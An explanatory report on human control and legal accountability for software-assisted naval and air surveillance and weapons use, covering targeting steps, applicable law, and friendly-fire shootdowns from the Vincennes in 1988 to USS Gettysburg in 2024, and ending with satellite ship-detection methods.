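# Human control and accountability for AI-driven maritime and air surveillance and response

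## From detecting a contact to firing on it

Navies, air forces and coast guards watch the sea and sky with radar, cameras and radio receivers, and software now does much of this work. Current programs detect ships and aircraft, sort them by type, propose some of them for attack and steer uncrewed craft, some of them armed. Human control here means that officers and operators can understand what the software is doing, limit it and stop it in time. Accountability means that a person or a state answers for the result when the software, or someone who relied on it, makes a mistake. Both depend on which step the software performs, how much time and information the officers and operators have, and which law governs the encounter.

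In a hypothetical case, a warship is sailing through busy coastal waters when its radar picks up a small boat seven nautical miles away, heading straight for it at 35 knots. The boat sends no signal on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to report their identity and position. If nothing changes, the boat will reach the warship in twelve minutes.

### Detection, tracking and classification

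Detection is the moment a sensor registers an object. From then on the object is called a contact, though nobody yet knows what it is. Tracking software joins successive radar echoes into a line with a course and a speed. By this point, someone has already decided how sensitive the radar should be. Raising the detection threshold removes wave crests that would otherwise fill the display, but it also loses small boats with wooden or fibreglass hulls. The watch officer sees a symbol on a screen, with a course, a speed and a distance.

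Cameras can supply information that radar lacks. SEA.AI, which makes camera software for ships, announced in October 2026 that the Florida boatbuilder MARTAC had fitted SEA.AI's system to uncrewed vessels. According to the company's press release, published by Naval News as *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026), the software labels each contact at the camera and sends out a type, a heading and a distance without anyone reviewing the imagery. To explain this design, SEA.AI cites a May 2026 voyage in which a MARTAC boat spent eight days by itself off California, more than 400 nautical miles from shore, and argues that no remote operator could have looked at pictures in time.

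Crewed aircraft can use a milder version. In *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026), Overwatch Imaging's chief executive, Greg Davis, describes a small computer that sits between the sensor and its operator, runs the search and alerts the crew when there is something to look at. Davis said that the US Navy collects far more data than its people can view. Both accounts come from sellers, and neither company gave an error rate. In this arrangement, the crew now judges what the software flags and may never look at a boat that it misses.

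Classification means deciding what type of object the contact is, such as a fishing boat, a ferry or a patrol craft. Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), who work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describe a similar encounter, also invented, in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*. A submarine scans the horizon through its mast camera. One neural network detects three vessels in the image, and a second, trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships, classifies them. It labels two as civilian, but its result for the third is inconclusive. The best match is "training ship", which the paper treats as more or less civilian, at 28 per cent, followed by "patrol boat", a military class, at 20 per cent.

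The display warns the officer and then shows which parts of the picture affect each score. The rigging raises the civilian score, and something on the bow raises the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaler's harpoon, and takes the submarine deeper to avoid a collision.

The photograph was chosen for this purpose, and the good outcome depended on the classifier's low scores. The classifier had apparently not been trained on whalers, and its scores were spread thinly enough to trigger the warning. But classifiers can also give a high score to a kind of object that was absent from their training. Then no warning appears, and the officer has no particular reason to zoom in.

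### From identification to damage assessment

Identifying the contact means deciding whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Software is less useful here. It can compare the boat's track with the usual traffic, match its image against a library and flag odd behaviour, but none of that establishes who is aboard or what they want. The missing AIS signal is also weak evidence. Many small boats never had AIS, and smugglers switch it off, as do fishermen who want to keep a good spot to themselves. SEA.AI's press release describes AIS as voluntary, which is roughly right for a boat this size but wrong for large ships on international voyages, which must carry it under the main treaty on safety at sea.

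So the officer looks for other evidence. The ship hails the boat by radio, sounds its horn, sends up a helicopter or fires a flare, and someone checks for intelligence about recent attacks in the area. If the boat turns away, it is most likely not attacking, but if it keeps coming, it may be carrying attackers or a crew with a broken radio.

Target nomination means proposing an attack on a particular contact, before anyone with authority has approved it. Software can now draft that proposal, ranking contacts by threat and recommending a response. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries mostly use decision support before the use of force, in planning and targeting, and afterwards, in evaluating attacks.

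Opinions differ on whether software should be used at this step. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist. They fear that the machine's output will become the main basis for life-and-death decisions. The ICRC accepts such tools as aids and thinks they may even spare civilians if people design and use them well. It insists that the law binds the people who use a system, so they must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful.

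On the warship, the disagreement is about where the officer starts. An officer who studies the whole picture may decide that the boat is the contact that matters, while one who opens a ranked list finds the boat already at the top and has to look for reasons to take it off. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) names two tendencies that make starting from the list risky. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and action bias is preferring to do something rather than wait.

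Firing requires approval from the commander, or from someone with the commander's delegated authority, under the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when and how it may use weapons. That person decides whether the boat is a lawful target, whether to fire now or wait, and which weapon to use. Most of the information is second-hand by this stage: a track, a label with a percentage, perhaps a still image, a recommendation, and whatever the watch officer has time to say. If nine of the twelve minutes have passed, the boat is less than two nautical miles away.

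Engagement is the use of a weapon against the contact. A gunner may aim and fire by hand. A guided missile homes in on the contact after launch. A loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles until it dives on a target, may be able to find the contact with its own sensors. Operators can call off only some weapons in flight, so for many others the launch is the last human decision.

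Someone must then find out what the weapon did. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and estimate whether the boat is still afloat or moving. A person decides whether to fire again, and by then there may be people in the water. In armed conflict, the law forbids attacks on the shipwrecked and requires the parties to search for them after a fight. A readout of "target not destroyed" therefore does not by itself justify a second shot.

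### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe a loop of sensing, deciding and firing, and sort systems by a person's place in it. With a person in the loop, the system needs that person's approval for each engagement. With a person on the loop, the system can fire by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

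An operator on the warship might have ten seconds to press yes or no, while the boat covers about 180 metres. The operator's one screen shows a red symbol, the word "hostile" and a percentage. There is no camera picture and no way to hail the boat, and two more contacts are waiting. Both this operator and the submarine officer in the whaler case are in the loop, but the officer could enlarge the image, weigh the evidence for both labels and choose something other than an attack. A supervisor on the loop who has four minutes, a live picture and a working stop button arguably has more control than the operator with ten seconds.

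The history of air defence supports this. According to Bode, states began to automate it in the 1960s because they doubted that crews could react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The operator's role shrank and became harder, while its label, such as "human in the loop", stayed the same. Operators now have little to do for long stretches, then must act on the output of a system they only partly understand, often within a couple of seconds.

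Bode also argues that states have not specified what the person is there for. The role could be to correct the machine's mistakes, to slow the process down, or to be held accountable afterwards. An operator with ten seconds can still be held accountable but has little chance of correcting a mistake. This problem has led to demands for "meaningful human control", which means that a person has enough understanding, and enough power to limit and intervene, to be responsible for the weapon's use. Some states want to write this requirement into law, but others resist.

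### Decision support, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system sorts data and makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or particular groups of targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The last two definitions follow the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the department to review in 2026.

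Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether a person chooses the specific target. If the operator picks a particular boat and a missile steers itself there, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found the boat, tracked it, drew the operator's attention to it and timed the shot. If the operator sends out an armed drone to destroy any fast boat that enters a ten-mile box, the weapon is autonomous, because nobody picked the specific boat it attacks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC makes nearly the same distinction and notes that autonomous weapons need not contain any AI; by its definition, a mine is a crude autonomous weapon.

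The same drone can be used with an operator in the loop or on the loop. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put that person in the loop. To determine which description applies on a given day, one would need to examine the orders and settings as well as the drone.

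### Where surveillance becomes military action

Until the warship identifies the boat, it does mostly what a coast guard does every day. The software may run exactly the same way before and after the change that follows.

Passing a boat's position to a shooter is the least visible step between detecting the boat and firing on it. A patrol aircraft can send the same coordinates to a rescue centre or a missile battery, and only the recipient's purpose differs. Cueing a weapon goes further because the track now points a gun or a missile seeker, so any error in the track also throws off the aim. Delegation goes further still. The commander authorises a system or a junior operator to fire on any contact that meets set conditions, and so has in effect decided whether to fire on the boat before it appears.

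Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The main treaty text defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so sending a message with coordinates is not itself an attack. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues, while acknowledging other views, that the attack begins when a person activates the system, because that is the last point at which anyone can make the judgements the law requires. On this reading, a commander who activates an armed drone at six in the morning must already be satisfied that every strike it might make in its assigned area that day would be lawful.

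Whether sensing data directly enables an attack matters first to the people who supply it. A live track that a missile crew uses as its aim point is part of the strike, unlike a monthly chart of shipping patterns, which is remote from any particular strike. In armed conflict, a civilian who sends targeting data for a specific attack may lose protection from attack while doing so, and a merchant ship that feeds an enemy's surveillance network may become a lawful target. A state that hands over a track knowing that its partner will use it for an unlawful strike may share the responsibility. The US directive covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms, so an unarmed surveillance drone can supply the decisive track without coming under the directive.

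### One boat, three bodies of law

International humanitarian law, the law on how armed conflict is fought, applies only if there is an armed conflict. Whether there is one depends on the facts, not on how a government describes the situation. If the boat belongs to an enemy in such a conflict, three basic rules govern the decision to fire.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A naval missile boat qualifies by its nature, but a civilian speedboat qualifies only because of how someone is using it or is about to use it, and it can stop qualifying within the hour.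 The ICRC considers targets that qualify only through their use badly suited to autonomous weapons, which match sensor readings to a general profile. A profile of "small, fast, heading for the ship" fits both an attacker and a teenager driving recklessly. In cases of doubt, treaty law requires attackers to presume that a person, or an object that normally serves civilian purposes, is civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For the warship, that harm depends on who else is nearby, such as people on a ferry behind the boat or passengers aboard the boat itself. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, to warn civilians who may be affected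 where circumstances permit, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, stresses that precautions must come before the proportionality judgement and continue during it. A careful estimate of casualties does not make up for an officer's failure to hail the boat when there was time.

Outside armed conflict, the people on the boat are at most suspects, and human rights law governs the use of force against them. Officers may use force only when absolutely necessary, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The normal outcome is a boarding and an arrest. Proportionality also means something different here, because officers must weigh the force against the threat the person poses and may not count military advantage. In a working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the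 ICRC (2026) judged that the use of autonomous weapons against people by police or other security forces would probably be incompatible with these rules.

The law of the sea determines who may stop the boat, and where. Within twelve nautical miles of the shore, policing belongs mainly to the coastal state. On the high seas, a vessel is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship may board it without consent only on limited grounds, such as suspicion of piracy or of having no nationality. The right to board a vessel does not include a right to sink it, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that officers who stop a ship must avoid force as far as possible and otherwise use no more than is reasonable and necessary. This law continues to apply during armed conflict, alongside the special rules of naval warfare. In both peace and war,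 the warship may defend itself against an attack that is under way or imminent, so its officers give great weight to the boat's speed.

If the warship fires and the boat turns out to have been carrying a family, the software cannot be held accountable. The ICRC holds that people remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. International law adds two more forms of responsibility.

State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for wrongful acts attributable to it and to repair the harm. A navy's acts count as acts of its state, whether a sailor fired the weapon or activated a system that fired by itself.

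Under command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it will often not cover an honest mistake by an operator who trusted a wrong label.

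## Air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 to 2024

Between 1988 and 2024, American air defences shot down an airliner and three friendly military jets by mistake. The missiles came from Aegis, a system that defends warships and the ships around them, and Patriot, a mobile battery that defends places on land. Official investigators compared what the equipment had shown with what the crews had believed.

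### How Aegis and Patriot work

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The radar follows many contacts at once, and the computers number each track and share it with other ships by data link. Operators at consoles in the combat information centre work from these tracks.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, commanders use it against missiles, aircraft and drones. Its software compares each track's speed, height and path with stored profiles, then labels the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

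Both systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers coded radio questions. IFF has several modes. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but normally only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Mode IV is encrypted so that only friendly forces can answer correctly. A correct Mode IV reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it could also come from an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

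Officers write rules in advance for what the computers should do with a track. Aegis crews call these rules doctrine. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one rule applied the label "assumed enemy" to unidentified aircraft flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and another alerted an operator to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away.

In manual mode, Aegis operators choose the target and the weapon and order the launch. In semi-automatic mode, the computers prepare the engagement, but a person must release the missile. In automatic mode, the system fires on any track that satisfies the rules unless someone stops it. A crew can apply different rules to different threats, such as manual control for aircraft and automatic engagement for sea-skimming missiles. Similarly, Patriot operators either approve each engagement or, in automatic mode, have a short time to cancel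 it. Details vary between versions, and the armed forces keep many of them secret.

These systems all used rule-based automation with thresholds that engineers and officers had set, not machine learning. The incidents are still relevant to AI because a learned classifier would replace only the sorting step. The crew would still have a few minutes to decide whether to believe a label on a screen, and the decision would be harder because nobody could look up the rule behind the label.

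### Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's path and the buttons that many of the operators pressed.

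Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that its air force shared with airlines, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship pursued them, opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship.

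The table compares the taped data with the crew's actions and reports. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Greenwich time | Recorded data | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, over the runway, answering in Mode III with code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
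| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports Mode II code 1100, which the crew associates with Iranian F-14s; another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises his hand in acknowledgement |
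| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Late in this minute, the tactical information coordinator begins reporting a falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key; crew members later recall 7,800 feet, 445 knots and a descent |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the launcher |
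| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner never descended before the missiles struck, and it never sent a Mode II code. Fogarty's team explained the code fairly convincingly. The supervisor used a separate IFF box that picked up replies from a distance he set by hand. He set it to Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, while the aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The Aegis computers never attached code 1100 to the airliner, but the supervisor announced the code on an internal voice circuit, and several people believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had also reported F-14s.

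The false descent is harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or might have read out only ranges, which were falling, and listeners took them for altitudes. The remembered figure of 7,800 feet matches the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. Navy medical staff who studied the testimony suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts later data to fit it.

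A crew member on the Vincennes could also have asked about the airliner by its old track number and received an answer about the wrong aircraft. The ship first listed the airliner as track 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that the American frigate USS Sides had given it. Within minutes a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. The investigators ruled out a mix-up on the data link itself, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

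Captain Will Rogers was directing the gun battle and relied on spoken reports from his senior air-warfare officer. That officer had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". On the Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the same track was an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and the captain judged that it was not a threat. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying directly at it.

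The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, held its own inquiry. It found the pilots properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly, according to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that ICAO also found the flight profile consistent with that of a commercial aircraft. ICAO concluded that only one challenge was specifically coded for the aircraft, and that the Vincennes had no equipment for listening to the aircraft's conversation with air traffic control, the article said.

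This weakens the American complaint that the pilots ignored repeated warnings. Of the nine warnings in the American record, five went out on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor, and several of these addressed an Iranian "fighter" or "F-14". The other four went out on the civil distress frequency. The Vincennes sent three of them, and the Sides sent the fourth, which included the aircraft's transponder code. The fourth was probably the challenge ICAO meant, and it came less than a minute before the Vincennes's captain turned the firing key. Fogarty himself thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency.

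US Department of Defense reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent decisive. He argued that without them the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards him and not answering. He also argued that a real attacker could have used a civil code and a civil air route.

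If Crowe was right, much of the blame belongs to the standing order to label every track from Iran "assumed enemy" at first. Crist ordered that guidance corrected. But Rogers had let the aircraft pass his 20-mile limit because the ship had detected no military radar on it. He was apparently still weighing evidence, so an accurate altitude might have affected his decision.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Pentagon nonetheless faulted one officer for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist had reported an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense directed him to withdraw it, according to a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum. The United States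 later paid compensation without accepting legal liability.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but were not generally tasked with shooting at aircraft. A friendly jet was therefore at risk mainly if the system misidentified it as a missile, which happened twice.

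On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew interrogated it by IFF and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

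The board criticised the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery depended on a radio relay through another unit and had a poor picture of the wider airspace. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

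On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, among the dead. The public findings on his case are limited. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report remains secret.

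The panel's public summary describes three shortcomings. Mode IV IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, the Aegis ships and the radar aircraft did not share one reliable picture of the airspace, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, its displays and its crew training suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the batteries were fighting.

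Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. At an error rate of one in 1,000, there would have been about 41 false alarms. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show how a classifier that is almost always right about aircraft can often be wrong when it reports a missile.

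The same panel judged that Patriot had probably intercepted all nine missiles and called its missile defence a "substantial success". In response to the shootdowns, it recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarised the panel's finding as Patriot having too much autonomy. That summary is fair but incomplete, because the panel did not want to abolish automatic operation, which it thought heavy missile attacks would require. In its 2005 assessment, DOT&E said that realistic battalion-level testing needed simulated friendly aircraft among the targets.

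In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the pilot's jet first.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Two decades later, an Aegis cruiser with the newest version of the system shot down an American jet it was supposed to protect (American Homefront Project, 2025). The cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was the air-defence commander for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Only hours earlier, the carrier group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. By the time the jets returned, the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air (The War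 Zone, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the next few minutes, drawing on the Navy's investigation. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements because one of the ship's helicopters was landing. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. An F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets was approaching the carrier to land when the Gettysburg's crew mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile. The pilot saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected before it hit.

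About a minute later, a second missile headed for another F/A-18 that was coming in to land. Its pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. The Gettysburg's crew either missed or ignored calls for a cease-fire.

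The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes displaying old information or failing to match replies to tracks. The watch team did not know it wasn't working that night. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft was also degraded. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected Aegis ships generally, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on Aegis defects.

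The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasised poor joint training, weak cohesion across the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. The Navy relieved the captain a little over a month after the incident. It said it had taken action against others but withheld their names and any punishments, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided the blame.

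### Separating the causes

In both 2003 shootdowns, the first error came from Patriot's software, which classified aircraft as missiles. On the Vincennes, a person labelled the aircraft an F-14, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. On the Gettysburg, the crew misidentified the aircraft, but faulty software had left them without evidence that might have corrected the mistake.

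IFF failed differently in each case. A stray reply made the Iranian airliner look military, while a missing reply removed the Tornado's best protection. The Gettysburg's fault was particularly dangerous because the crew did not know about it. An operator who knows the IFF is down may look for other evidence, but one who assumes it works may treat the lack of a friendly reply as a warning sign.

The displays made errors harder to catch. The Vincennes's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended a simple marker for "ascending" or "descending". The firing controls were also awkward. The tapes show the ship's air-warfare coordinator repeatedly pressing buttons out of sequence, while a missile operator asked more than 20 times for the radar illumination the missiles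 needed.

Training and organisation affected how crews checked one another's work. Before deploying to the Gulf, Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him. That officer had to supervise the air picture for several ships while talking to headquarters by radio, and a less experienced officer took over his old post. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on reports from the air-defence operators. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice at bringing the carrier's jets home through the group's own defences. The ship had also not taken part in planning that day's strikes.

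The crews were also expecting an attack, with good reason. Iranian boats were fighting the Vincennes, Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, and Houthi weapons had just flown at the Truman group. A crew should consider a threat more likely in such conditions. The mistake was to count that expectation twice, first as a reason to suspect the track and then as a reason not to check reports that seemed to confirm it was hostile.

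### Whether a human decision would have prevented the shootdowns

A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would not have saved Flight 655, because the captain turned the key himself. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Gettysburg also decided to fire, so a person made the decision in at least three of the four cases. The public evidence on White's F/A-18 is too limited to say how much an operator could have done.

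Better decisions were possible in these cases. On the Vincennes, a glance at a console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, although Crowe doubted that this would have changed the outcome. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. In the Red Sea, the carrier and its pilots knew that friendly jets were landing, and someone on the cruiser did not fire at the third jet. More human control would have helped only if it had provided better information or a real chance to stop the firing. Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that an extra approval step often provides neither.

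Defenders of automatic fire reply that a missile attack leaves no time for this kind of checking. For some missiles that is nearly true. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds. At twice the speed of sound, it takes about 40. In that time the crew must detect it, track it and launch an interceptor, which needs time to reach it. Approving each shot by hand against several missiles at once could easily lead to the loss of the ship.

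The argument is weaker for the Vincennes. Rogers knew about the approaching aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. His deadline depended on the belief that it was an F-14, which might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so the doubtful identification created much of the time pressure. The crews that fired in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases had a harder choice, because a real missile could have hit them while they waited for proof.

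Automatic fire is easiest to justify against tracks that no crewed aircraft could produce, such as a ballistic missile's steep, very fast descent. Even then, the classification can be wrong, as the 2003 F/A-18 case shows. The argument for a human check is much stronger for slower tracks that could be either a missile or a jet, as is the argument for giving that person an independent way to identify the aircraft.

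### Why navies accept automatic fire from Phalanx

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rapid-fire gun with its own radar, built to hit missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode it searches for fast incoming objects, identifies which ones threaten the ship, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. Operators choose when to enable this mode and can order the gun to hold fire. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about five seconds.

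Many navies use Phalanx or similar guns, and US policy exempts such supervised defences from its special review of autonomous weapons. The gun's short range limits where it can do harm, and it reacts to how an object moves towards the ship, so it need not judge whether a distant aircraft belongs to an enemy. Leaving the automation off can also lead to deaths, as the USS Stark's Phalanx was on standby when missiles struck the ship in 1987.

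The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically, has hit friendly forces by accident. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at decoy material that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, but the crew survived. Officers therefore restrict automatic fire when friendly ships or aircraft are close. On the morning the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

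## How often ship detectors err, and how often people catch the error

Researchers have measured how often a classifier errs and how often a person notices, but in separate studies. The shootdown inquiries could not establish either rate because each explained a single event. Computer scientists have tested ship-detection software on satellite images they had labelled, while social scientists have given volunteers bad advice from a machine and counted how many followed it.

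### Finding ships that send no AIS signal

Ship detection usually starts with satellite radar. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends pulses towards the sea at an angle and combines the echoes it collects along its path into an image. Smooth water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, while a ship's metal sides and corners send much of it back, so the ship appears as a few bright pixels on a dark background. Radar works at night and through cloud. Optical satellite images are easier for people to interpret, but they require daylight and a clear sky.

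The traditional detection method compares each pixel with the water around it. Software calculates the average brightness of the surrounding pixels and how much they vary, then flags any pixel that stands out by more than a set amount. This takes little computing power, but specialists have to retune the software for different seas and satellites, and it doesn't show what the object is. A neural network trained on labelled images can learn what counts as unusual in different conditions, and can estimate an object's length and type at the same time.

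The software then compares its detections with AIS messages, but ships rarely transmit at the exact moment the satellite takes the image. A ship travelling at ten knots covers about 300 metres a minute, so the position it sent five minutes earlier is about 1.5 kilometres from where it appears in the image, and perhaps right beside another ship. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing fleets, uses messages from before and after the image to calculate how probable each pairing of ship and detection is. Vessels without a plausible match are called "dark" vessels.

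Most dark vessels are probably not hiding from anyone in particular. A 2024 global mapping study in Nature combined satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS data and estimated that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking.

A false AIS position causes errors in two places. Radar detects a ship with no matching AIS signal at the vessel's real location, while AIS shows the vessel somewhere it isn't. If another vessel is near the false position, the software may give that vessel the wrong identity.

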